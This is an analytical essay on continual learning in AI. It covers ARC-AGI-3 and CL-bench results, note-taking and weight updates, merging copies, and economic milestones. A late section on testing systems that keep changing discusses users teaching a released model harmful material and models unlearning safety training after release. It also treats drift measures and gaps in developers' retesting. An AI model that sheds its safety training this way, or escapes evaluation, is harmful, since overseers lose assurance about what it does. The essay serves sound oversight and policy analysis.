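A harness tailored to the games can raise a model's score greatly, but not on every game. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one game without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers at Duke University had built using a few public games. On another game it scored 0% both ways. Strands Agents claims that Claude Opus 5 scores 99.95% with its harness. Outside researchers can normally test only on the 25 public games, so the claim presumably concerns those. They are easier than the hidden games, and the ARC Prize Foundation has published a harness that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. The claim is therefore hard to compare with Opus 5's official score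 of 30.16%.

Harnesses don't always matter this much. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on 45 programming tasks with different versions of its harness, including one without the file-editing tools and one released a year earlier. The number of tasks the model passed never changed by more than one. One possible reason is that a programmer's unfinished work stays in files, which the model can reread, whereas a player's understanding of a game is lost unless something records it.

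With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once a leading model had learned how a game worked, it generally played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people even when they succeeded. Astra kept notes in its own compact shorthand, recording positions, rules and the order of planned moves. In a separate set-up that let it run code, it wrote a program to solve a maze game and extended the program when guards and moving patrols appeared in later levels.

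This sample efficiency was expensive. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted.

### What a test without a teacher can show

ARC-AGI-3 shows that a model can work out unfamiliar rules from a few observations. A pupil needs this ability too, because teachers leave things out. But a model could play every game in ARC-AGI-3 well and still misunderstand a teacher's correction, or fail to ask what the teacher meant.

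The games are also simpler than most jobs. They always respond to an action in the same way, their goals are fixed, and reaching a new level shows that the player has succeeded. The score covers only a player's first encounter with each game, so it doesn't measure whether the player could still play it a month later. Researchers could add a teacher quite easily. Someone who knows a game could explain its first level to one copy of a model, and researchers could compare that copy's actions on later levels with those of an untaught copy.

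Training on similar material may explain some of the rise. The foundation suspects that this happened with its older puzzles. While solving one, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct ARC number codes for colours, although its instructions mentioned neither ARC nor the codes. The hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 were designed to differ from the public ones, which makes memorising answers difficult. A developer could still train a model on thousands of similar games it had made itself, and no one could tell from the score alone.

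In June 2026 *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warned that tests of this type may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. It also noted that a system could know more than educated adults and still score near the floor on ARC's tests of novel reasoning. That described the leading models well in March, but it did not fit Astra three months after the warning. In OpenAI's announcement of Astra, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation praised how efficiently the model learns to solve new environments, but the foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

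### Learning from new documents

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can learn from written material. It contains 500 sets of documents and 1,899 tasks. A model gets the documents in its context window and has to apply them. Experts wrote the documents so that models couldn't rely on prior knowledge, for example by inventing a country's legal system, changing a scientific definition or using very specialised material. One model tested without the documents solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, so prior knowledge was little help.

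In one task, the model reads the manual for a fleet of delivery drones. A user wants an urgent delivery of hazardous goods in gusting wind and demands a command that would skip the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the command, which doesn't exist. But its alternative left out the request for airspace clearance that the manual requires, along with the drone's number and the destination that the user had given.

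Experts wrote an average of nearly 17 yes-or-no checks for each task, and another model applied them. An answer counted as correct only if it passed every check. Ten leading models from 2025 solved an average of 17.2% of the tasks. GPT-5.1 did best with 23.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 21.1%, while the newer GPT-5.2 solved only 18.1%. GPT-5.1 solved over 40% of the tasks on applying legal and technical regulations. The models did worst, averaging 11.8%, when they had to infer laws from data or reason about a simulated environment, where no document states the rule. The main results include no human score. Experts took about 20 hours to write each set of documents and its tasks, so an ordinary new employee would probably also miss some of the checks.

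Many answers came close to passing under the strict marking. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, found that GPT-5.1 passed 76% of the individual checks but only 22.55% of the tasks. In 281 tasks it failed exactly one check. About three-quarters of those failures concerned a local rule, such as a required label, the order of steps or the treatment of a special case. For example, a manual may require a log to contain a particular warning whenever an event number is missing. A model that notices the missing number but leaves out the warning fails.

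Nearly all of these rules were in the documents, but the user's question pointed to fewer than a quarter of them. When Zhong and colleagues told the model to list the rules before answering, its lists covered 94.4% of the relevant checks. They then had it write an answer, check it against the list and fix any violations, which raised its score to 28.14%. Lists from other tasks made results worse than no list at all, so the improvement depended on having the right rules. Twelve other methods, including several that searched the documents for relevant passages, raised the ordinary score by less than one point or lowered it.

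*From Context to Skills* (2026) reports a similarly sized gain from having a model first extract reusable skills from the documents. GPT-5.1's score rose from 21.1% to 25.8%. GPT-5.1's starting score differs across the three papers, presumably because their settings differ, so the gains within each paper are more reliable than comparisons between papers.

The choice of judge can matter even more. In *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), GPT-5.4 marked the answers, and none of the five models tested scored above 7%, with GPT-5.4 itself at 3.73%. The paper attributes the low scores partly to formatting errors and partly to a strict judge. When an answer must pass every check, a little extra strictness has a large effect. If a judge wrongly failed 5% of checks at random, a perfect answer with 17 checks would pass only 42% of the time.

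None of these papers tested a model as recent as Astra, so 28% probably understates what the best current systems can do. The documents are tidier than what many employees work with. Epoch AI describes a companion test, CL-bench Life, whose 405 tasks draw on everyday messages, scattered notes and records of people's activities. This is closer to a new employee's first week, when the relevant rule may be somewhere in a long email thread.

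### Improving with experience and remembering it

*Continual Learning Exam*, the test built around professional assignments, measures how much agents improve when they learn which category of requirement they missed. The table shows results from October 2026 for models in their own companies' programming harnesses:

| Model | First trial | Second trial | Tokens, first trial | Tokens, second trial |
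|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.2% | 47.7% | 381 million | 521 million |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.0% | 40.2% | 471 million | 1,009 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.8% | 33.2% | 131 million | 152 million |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 27.8% | 33.2% | 130 million | 135 million |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 20.3% | 25.3% | 131 million | 134 million |

Every model improved, and Sonnet 5 closed half of its gap with Opus 5. But Sonnet 5 used more than twice as many tokens on its second trial, so it may have gained partly by working longer. A second attempt can also help without feedback, as the librarian's "Are you sure?" showed. Even if all the improvement came from learning, Sonnet 5's normalized gain would be only 18% and Opus 5's about 10%. The assignments also get harder at higher levels. On the second trial, Opus 5 passed 86% at the lowest of the five levels and 23% at the highest.

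Improvement on a second trial doesn't show that a lesson lasts. Hendrycks and colleagues included long-term memory storage among their ten abilities in 2025, and gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero for it. They regarded very long context windows as compensating for this weakness rather than curing it. A current assistant with saved notes would probably earn some of those points today, since it can look up an address that a user mentioned that morning. It would have more trouble applying a user's corrections consistently for weeks, because agents often fail to act on stored notes, and a test of factual recall wouldn't show whether the assistant had kept a skill.

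### Models and children on the same task

Few tests give a model and a child the same thing to learn. One exception uses a box that lights up when someone puts the right blocks on it. Usually one right block is enough, but some boxes need two at once. In *When Children Are Better (or at Least More Open-Minded) Learners Than Adults* (2014), Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues showed both kinds of box to preschool children and adults. After seeing a box that needed two blocks, the children were more willing than the adults to apply that rule to new blocks.

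GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave language models a text version of the problem in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*. The models did well when one block was enough but often failed to discover that a box needed two, even when the evidence was just as strong. Their pattern of answers was more like adults' than children's, perhaps because they learned from text that adults wrote. Newer models may do better, but Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 don't show whether they do, because the foundation compared it with adults.

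The comparison suggests that learning like a child can be a hard standard to meet even where children know less, because a preschool child has fewer expectations to overcome. A model that has learned the usual rules for sorting books might be slow to pick up that, in this library, an annotated cookbook belongs in local history.

### What companies have released

Many assistants now appear to remember their users. According to Transformer, Claude does this with saved notes rather than changes to its weights. OpenAI uses compaction in ChatGPT and Codex to help a model keep track of a long task. Of these features, compaction has the strongest evidence of a benefit, because ARC Prize tested it independently. However, it helped with learning during a game, which is not evidence that a user's lesson will last until next month.

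Context windows have not removed the need for notes. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a report on a weekly model ranking dated 30 November, lists windows of 1 million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon. Several models already had windows at least that large at the start of the year, and 1 million tokens would hold only about a week of the library system's work in the six-month example.

Some products do let customers change a model's weights. Google's Vertex AI, a platform for building commercial applications, offers LoRA adjustments to Gemini models. The customer has to supply training examples and start a round of training, so this is closer to ordinary fine-tuning than to teaching a colleague. Cursor Tab, as Javed described it, learns from all its users at once, so it has no single teacher. Google has also published a research design called Titans, in which a small module changes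 its own weights in response to surprising input while the main model stays fixed. This doesn't show that the Gemini models available to customers learn this way.

Companies' announcements can make improvement from one model to the next look like learning on the job. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, ten weeks after Fable 5.1. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that the score on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, rose from 27.6% to 64.9%. Anthropic says the new model can control robots on tasks for which it was never explicitly trained, which would mean its training produced skills that transfer well. But the higher score came from a different model, not from Fable 5.1 learning to control the robot during those ten weeks.

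The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores also came from a succession of new models. Frequent releases reduce the need for continual learning when many customers want the same improvement, but they don't help a library with its own 30 rules, because no developer will include those rules in the next version.

### Sholto Douglas's prediction

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Dario Amodei had said in August 2025 that Anthropic had some evidence that the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". Transformer, which quotes both remarks, reports that some people wondered whether Anthropic's researchers knew something others did not.

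Whether Douglas was right depends on what counts as satisfying. If it is enough for an assistant to keep useful notes and finish long projects without losing track, he was largely right. But note-taking products were already common when the year began, so on this reading he predicted an improvement to existing products. The prediction is more interesting if it means that an ordinary user can teach a released system a new skill, and the system still has that skill and its old ones several weeks later.

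By that standard, the prediction had not come true by the end of November 2026. Self-distillation and grafting were real progress, but neither was a product that learns from a few hours of correction. The tests of released models measured improvement within a game, within a set of documents or on a second attempt. A successful month-long teaching trial could still prove Douglas right, even if the system kept the lesson in its notes. Douglas also predicted that robotics would "start working much, much faster than people expect". The jump on RoboDojo fits that prediction better, although the result is from a simulation and was announced by the company itself.

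### Expert skills and learning abilities

Turing and Nilsson expected to build a learner first and then teach it expert skills, and Carmack expects AI at a toddler's level before AI at a human level. Language models have partly reversed this order. In July 2026, OpenAI credited GPT-5.6 Sol with solving longstanding open mathematical problems, such as the cycle double cover conjecture. On the Standard harness, the same model scored 7.8% on games that members of the public can learn in a few minutes.

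Expert skills have continued to improve. In the September round of tests in *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), Astra solved 91 of 100 mathematics questions, including 41 that no model had solved in the project's first stage. Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2* gives Claude Fable 5.2's scores in programming, scientific research and operating a computer. Most of these figures have no human score for comparison, so "expert" describes the kind of work and doesn't necessarily mean that the models outperform experts.

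The reversal is only partial, because Astra has since learned new games very efficiently. The table lists expert skills on the left and learning abilities on the right, but the entries in a row are not matched pairs.

| Expert skill | Learning ability | Do current systems have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced mathematics: Astra solved 91 of 100 questions | Working out an unfamiliar game without instructions | Yes, within a game: Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's context management |
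| Fixing software: Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2 | Applying all the rules in new documents | Partly: GPT-5.1 reached 28.1% with help; the papers above did not test newer models such as Astra |
| Scientific research tasks: Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science | Improving after limited feedback | Partly: gains of 5 to 13 points on a second trial |
| Operating a computer: Fable 5.2 scored 89.3% on part of OSWorld 2.1 | Keeping a taught skill for weeks while learning other things | Partly: notes can preserve facts and rules, but the tests above did not measure a skill after weeks |
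| Difficult questions across many subjects: Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools | Storing one user's lesson in the weights without engineers or loss of old skills | No: laboratory methods have come closer, but the released products described above do not do it |

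## Whether passing would be a milestone

If a released system passed the whole library trial, including the tests a month later, people might call this a milestone in three senses. It would be a scientific milestone if researchers had found a mechanism that earlier systems lacked, an economic one if employers could hand over work that they previously had to keep, and a predictive one if AI progressed faster afterwards.

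Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, argued in 2026 that "AGI" has stopped being a useful term because AI's abilities are too uneven to meet all of its definitions at about the same time. AI might have done so if it had progressed smoothly from preschooler to high schooler to PhD graduate. She advises people who expect a sudden change to name the specific milestone that would trigger it. One of her examples is AI that is "as adaptable as humans", which she thinks could cause massive job losses.

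### A learner that scientists can study

Carmack's case for the toddler is mainly about research:

1. The brain uses techniques that no existing model has.
2. Researchers can't properly study these techniques in a machine until they have one that people can interact with and teach.
3. Once they have one, large numbers of engineers, psychologists and other scientists can work on it.

He concludes that a toddler-level machine would open the remaining problems to ordinary research.

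The third premise is plausible. A psychologist could save a software learner at any moment, give each of a hundred copies a different lesson, and see which lessons made a difference. She can't do this with children because she can't raise the same child twice.

The second premise is weaker, because researchers already study learning in machines that nobody would compare to a toddler, as in the work on forgetting and loss of plasticity. How much a new machine would add depends on how it passes the trial. If its developers only lengthened the context window and improved the notes, researchers would be studying a familiar system with more storage. If the machine changed its weights after a few dozen corrections and kept its old skills, researchers would have something new to explain. Testing the machine without its notes would help tell these cases apart.

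The scientific claim would fail if engineers removed the supposedly new mechanism and the system still passed, or if another company got the same result by training an ordinary model for longer. Supporters of more training expect the second outcome. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel summarized their argument that many "fundamental" problems in language processing disappeared when developers used enough computing power.

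There may also be no clear point at which a system becomes teachable. If teachability comes in degrees, and nothing special happens at any one degree, then any threshold is a choice. The six choices in the library trial show how much room there is for disagreement. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, an essay on AI risk, argues instead that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, and can't be truly transformative without it. If so, a small change in design might suddenly reduce the corrections a system needs from thousands to dozens on many kinds of task at once.

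Scores on ARC-AGI-3 passed through several intermediate levels in 2026, which suggests that the ability to learn improves by degrees. This evidence is limited because an average over many games can rise gradually even if a model's understanding of each game arrives suddenly. A chosen threshold can still be useful, just as driving tests are useful even though driving ability also comes in degrees.

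### Work that people can hand over

An employer can set the threshold by comparing teaching time with time saved. If the librarian spends six hours teaching a system that saves her two hours a week, she recovers her time in three weeks. If the system forgets everything each weekend, she has to reteach it, spending six hours a week to save two. The break-even point differs from job to job, but an employer can calculate it.

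Nilsson's argument extends this reasoning to the whole economy:

1. People do thousands of different jobs for pay.
2. An educable system could learn any of them.
3. Teaching one system all these jobs would cost less than building a special-purpose program for each.

One educable system could replace thousands of programs. Suppose, with invented figures, that the system costs $1 billion to develop, and that each job costs $5,000 to teach or $200,000 to write a special-purpose program for. Teaching saves $195,000 per job, so the educable system becomes cheaper after about 5,100 jobs. If each library's sorting rules count as a separate job, there are far more jobs than that.

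Brooks questioned whether learning should replace ordinary programs. He asked whether enthusiasts for learning would want their payroll department or the tax authority to use a spreadsheet, or a neural network that had learned from millions of spreadsheets. A spreadsheet is clearly better for exact calculations. But a taught system could use the spreadsheet as a clerk does, so Nilsson's argument still holds if the system takes over the clerk's work rather than the program's.

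A more serious objection is that employers now have an option Nilsson did not consider. They can give expert work to a language model with fixed weights, without waiting for a teachable system, if the model already has expert skills and its notes can hold the local details. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor imagine a model of this kind in *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay in AI as Normal Technology. It can find any web page and run any program, but it can't acquire new skills from experience unless its developers retrain it. If asked to play chess, it downloads a chess engine and wins. They think it could meet some definitions of AGI but would probably fail badly at many real tasks. They also expect AI to transform society long before it is humanlike in every respect, even while it lacks "a toddler's understanding of the world" in some ways.

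*What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* gives a possible explanation for this combination of strengths and weaknesses. It suggests that training mostly builds crystallized intelligence, the patterns a model has already learned, and that this is enough for surprising skill at many tasks. On this view, fluid intelligence, the ability to work out something new, remains much weaker than in people of similar skill. The essay says the evidence is unclear.

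Other people argue that frozen skills, however expert, are not general intelligence. Competitors' strategies, laws and customers all change. We expect a skilled person to adjust, and a system that can't do so after a few examples will fall behind. *General intelligence*, a reference article, illustrates the difference with animals. Bees are born able to build hives and beavers able to build dams, but a human can look at both and imagine a dam with a honeycomb structure inside. On this view, a frozen expert is like a beaver with thousands of instincts. OpenAI Five lost to ordinary players within days of its public release, which is consistent with this view.

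By this argument, a system must also learn quickly. One that updated its weights every night but needed 5,000 corrections for each new rule would still fall behind if the rules changed every month.

However, a model with fixed weights can still change its behaviour. GPT-6 Astra, for example, learned the ARC-AGI-3 games within its context window. In jobs that change slowly, updates can also wait until the next model is trained. The argument is therefore convincing about private or fast-changing work, and reasonable as a proposal for how to use the word "intelligence". It doesn't show that employers must wait for a teachable system before giving other expert work to AI.

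Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly against treating any capability as an economic milestone. A new ability affects the economy only when organizations adopt it. Adoption requires useful products, trained workers, reorganized businesses and suitable laws, and it took decades for electricity, computing and the internet. They conclude that no capability threshold will have a sudden economic effect. For example, they say society shouldn't let AI run large experiments on people by itself, so AI can't fully take over a medical researcher's job however capable it becomes. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) summarises their conclusion as saying that AGI is not a clear or actionable threshold.

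This argument is weaker against a teachable system than against one with fixed skills, because part of the delay comes from fitting a product to each organization. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan said that AI can learn to handle unusual cases, but often only by doing real tasks within organizations, which limits the speed of progress. A system that learned an organization's unusual cases in six hours, without months of engineering, would raise that limit. Legal and social barriers would remain, however, and the system would still need permission to practise on patients, for example.

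Narayanan and Kapoor also expect workers to move to tasks machines have not yet taken over. This protects workers as long as they learn new tasks faster than machines do. A system that met Toner's standard of human adaptability could also learn each new job they moved to. Carmack told Dallas Innovates that customers might one day order "five Franks today and 10 Amys" from a cloud service, and these AI workers would be as available for the new jobs as for the old ones.

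Nilsson's employment test would be a reasonable measure of the economic claim. The claim would look wrong if systems passed teaching trials but employers still spent as much time teaching and checking them as they would doing the work themselves. It would also look wrong if models that couldn't retain what they were taught took over the same jobs just as cheaply.

### Whether faster progress would follow

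If a machine reached toddler level, we would still know little about what it would do next, although calling it a toddler suggests that it will grow up. We expect human toddlers to become capable adults because nearly all of them do, but they do so through a developing brain, a body, and years of care and schooling. A machine could match a toddler's performance without any of these. Brooks allowed that machines might gain children's abilities in quite different ways, as airplanes fly differently from birds. He also wrote that achieving all four of his child-level goals would be only "a small part of the way" to human-level intelligence.

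Early learning has led to little in some cases, such as Cog's pointing and the networks that lost their plasticity in Dohare and colleagues' experiments.

The best reply is that learning differs from most of the abilities on Brooks's list. Recognising chairs as well as a two-year-old doesn't make a machine better at anything else, but learning one lesson may make the next easier. The library could check this by counting the corrections the system needs on each of many jobs. If it needs 90 for the first job, 45 for the tenth and 20 for the hundredth, its ability to learn is growing. If it always needs 90, it is useful, but its early success predicts only more success of the same kind. If the number rises, the system is losing plasticity.

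A different argument for faster progress relies on copying. Patel put it to Sutskever as an account of Sutskever's own vision:

1. Copies of one model can do different jobs at the same time, and each can learn its job.
2. Developers can combine what the copies have learned into a single model.
3. People cannot merge their minds in this way.

The combined model could then do every job in the economy. Patel thought it would in effect be superintelligent, even if it never improved its own software. Sutskever replied more cautiously that very rapid economic growth was possible but its speed was hard to predict, because even a very efficient worker has to deal with a big world whose parts move at different speeds. He also thought that regulation might hold back deployment and that growth would be faster in countries with friendlier rules.

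The second premise depends on solving catastrophic forgetting. Suppose developers merge the lessons of 100 copies into the main model one after another, and each merge preserves 99% of the model's earlier skill. After 100 merges, the share that remains is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. Small improvements in each merge matter a great deal:

| Skill preserved by each merge | After 10 merges | After 100 | After 1,000 |
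|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | Less than 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A model would lose the least of the skills it learned last. If it kept 99% of its existing skills each time it learned a new job, then after 100 new jobs it would retain about 63% of its skill at those jobs on average, and 37% of its original skills.

These rates are assumptions, and experiments with a few skills can't show which row is realistic. Shenfeld and colleagues' self-distillation preserved skills well over a sequence of three, but after the two later rounds the first skill would still be at 98% with the 99% rate and at 99.8% with the 99.9% rate. Few tests could detect that difference, although it determines whether the model is still useful after 100 merges.

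Developers could reduce the loss by merging copies in pairs, then repeatedly merging the results in pairs. A hundred copies would need seven rounds, since 2<sup>7</sup> is 128. If each round preserved 99% of a skill, about 93% would remain at the end (0.99<sup>7</sup>). However, later rounds might cause more interference because they merge models that each combine dozens of jobs. Jobs also change, so developers would have to keep merging. If they went through all seven rounds every week for a year, less than 3% would remain of a skill that no copy practised. A copy that still did the job could restore the skill, so rarely needed skills, such as handling an emergency, would be most at risk.

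Copies could also pool their notes without changing the weights. A thousand jobs with 240,000 tokens of notes each would produce 240 million tokens, but a copy would need to load only the notes for its current job. Old lessons would be preserved, and employers would get much of the benefit that Patel described. They would not get a single model that had learned every job and could use what bookbinding has in common with surgery. Some employers would refuse to share either notes or weights, because corrections may contain secrets, such as those of a law firm's clients.

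Patel mentioned another route to faster progress, in which the learning system becomes as good as people at AI research and then improves itself. Passing the library trial would be weak evidence that a system could do this. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AGI could arrive long before or long after self-improving AI, and they want separate warning systems for self-improvement. A company could test Patel's idea directly by measuring how much teaching the system needs before it can run a useful experiment.

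The predictive claim would be wrong if the hundredth job took as much teaching as the first, merged models lost old skills about as fast as they gained new ones, and research continued at its previous pace. A teachable system could still be valuable to employers.

### Testing a system that keeps changing

Developers do most of their testing for dangerous abilities before they release a model, which makes sense if the model stays the same afterward. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, point out that this approach assumes a model's abilities depend mainly on the computing power and data used in training. A system that learns after release does not fit that assumption. They write that a malicious user could make a safe model unsafe by feeding it harmful material, or the model could accidentally unlearn its safety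 training while learning something else.

Keeping lessons in notes avoids only part of the problem. The weights stay as the developer tested them, and an inspector can read the notes, but a note can explain how to do something the model couldn't do in the test.

Harmful knowledge can also come from a well-meaning teacher. The lawyer Rahul Matthan, writing in Mint in 2026, imagines a model that learns from every opinion and correction in a law firm. It becomes very good at judging what the law permits, and so also at finding loopholes that criminals could use. A model that learns in a hospital might work out which treatments could kill a patient without anyone noticing. Experienced lawyers and doctors know such things too, but a model, unlike a person, can be stolen and copied.

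Matthan adds that regulators often use a model's size or training compute to decide which models to scrutinize, and that a small model could learn enough to outperform those models. His evidence, SEAL's result on eight hand-picked puzzles, is weak.

Teaching could also make systems safer. In the interview with Sutskever, Patel argued that airplanes and Linux became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them. Sutskever said he now places more importance on releasing AI gradually. A librarian who can correct a system's harmful habit immediately doesn't have to wait for the next model. But engineers test a change to an airplane's design before passengers depend on it, while a taught system might act on a bad lesson within seconds.

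According to *In-Cell Learning* (2026), the main drawback of learning after release is "loss of certification" rather than computing time. A released model's safety reviews, test reports and approvals all apply to one specific set of weights. The paper proposes a way for a model to update its weights while running, without changing the released file. An unchanged file is easier to track, but the old reports don't describe the running model if it behaves differently from the one in the file.

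Repeating every test after every lesson would be impractical. Suppose a developer claims that a model gives dangerous answers to at most 1 in 1,000 requests of a certain kind. *R-BED* (2026), a proposal for continuous evaluation, would accept the claim only if the developer had set that threshold before testing and the upper bound on the rate of dangerous answers did not exceed it. When a test finds no dangerous answers, the 95% upper bound is about 3 divided by the number of requests, so the developer would need about 3,000 requests. If 1,000 customers each taught their own copy ten lessons a day, testing after every lesson would take about 30 million requests a day.

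*R-BED* therefore attaches to each conclusion the conditions that would require reassessment. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which concerns robots and other physical systems, suggests a few targeted tests after a minor change and a new evaluation after a change to core behaviour or physical authority. For medicine, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) reports a proposal by Rosenthal and colleagues to update AI systems under the rules of a continuing clinical trial. It also recommends limited releases with stopping conditions fixed in advance.

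Minor changes are hard to identify. A rule about stamped books is harmless, but training a model to remember it could also make the model more likely to help with something dangerous. *Thomson* (2026), a report on continually trained models, says evaluators should compare such a model with its starting version, including on abilities its developers did not intend to change.

*RADE* (2026) offers a simple measure for this comparison. Evaluators send the same requests to both versions and record whether each one answers, declines, passes the request to a person or takes an action:

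drift = share of requests for which the two versions choose different outcomes

If 12 of 1,000 requests have different outcomes, drift is 1.2%, and someone should inspect those 12, since some of the changes may be improvements. The measure can't detect a change from a correct answer to a wrong one, because both versions answered, so *RADE* recommends scoring correctness as well. If a lesson affects only 1 request in 10,000, a random set of 1,000 will also miss the change about 90% of the time.

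*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) lists ways to make retesting easier. Evaluators can reuse tasks and scoring rules, keep a log of changes and run a new version alongside the old one before relying on it. According to the paper, some models will change too quickly for a proposed use to be practical, but that doesn't make evidence about an earlier version apply to the new one. A hospital could allow lessons only once a month and test them together, but it would then lose much of the benefit of an AI that learns immediately.

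Developers also might not choose to test frequently. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that they have an incentive to release systems quickly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 0% for evaluation frequency because its policy set neither a fixed interval between tests nor an amount of additional training compute that would trigger new ones. According to the policy, the developer typically repeats evaluations as a model "nears or completes training", which would be too early to catch anything users taught it.

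Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers keep evaluating models after release and watch public leaderboards, research papers and social media for new ways to increase the models' abilities. This could reveal a widely shared technique, but not what one hospital had privately taught its copy. They also discuss having the cloud companies that run the models monitor them, but acknowledge that privacy, technology and cost are serious obstacles. *R-BED* calls the benefit of its own monitoring scheme a hypothesis. These proposals identify a real gap, but none yet shows that repeated testing would catch a dangerous lesson in time.

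### Who answers for a harmful lesson

Matthan bases his liability proposal on the law for household electricity. When houses first got electric power, bad wiring gave people shocks and started fires. The law eventually made the power company responsible only as far as the meter, and the household responsible for everything beyond it. Similarly, AI developers would have to build safety guardrails that survive the forgetting caused by later learning. Once they had done so, the organization using the model would be strictly liable for any harm from what it taught the model, meaning it would have to pay even if it had taken precautions.

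Strict liability gives the teacher, who often knows most about the lesson, a strong reason to be careful. But the analogy to household wiring is weak in an important respect, because a library has no practical way to see what a lesson did to a model's weights, whereas a household can have an electrician inspect its wiring. If training on book-sorting rules also changed how the model answered medical questions, the developer's choice of learning method would be part of the cause. Strict liability could also discourage small organizations from teaching their systems at all, unless they could buy insurance.

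The requirement for durable guardrails therefore matters more than the meter. A court would need to know how many lessons the guardrails should survive, and whether those lessons include deliberate attempts to remove them. Developers could teach copies of the system a standard set of ordinary and hostile lessons, then repeat the safety tests. Without an agreed standard, a developer could claim to have done enough after very little testing.

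Goemans and colleagues instead think that when a company builds a product much more capable than the model inside it, that company is best placed to take at least some responsibility for the risks. They note that product liability and data protection laws often require this already. Their approach suits a software company with its own engineers better than a library with one librarian. They also admit that the relevant companies would be hard to identify among so many.

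Pooling lessons from different users makes Matthan's boundary harder to apply. Suppose one hospital teaches its copy a dangerous shortcut, the developer merges the lesson into the main model, and a patient at a second hospital dies as a result. Under strict liability for users, the second hospital might have to pay for a lesson it never gave and couldn't see. The developer chose to collect and distribute the lesson, so there is little reason for its liability to end at Matthan's boundary.
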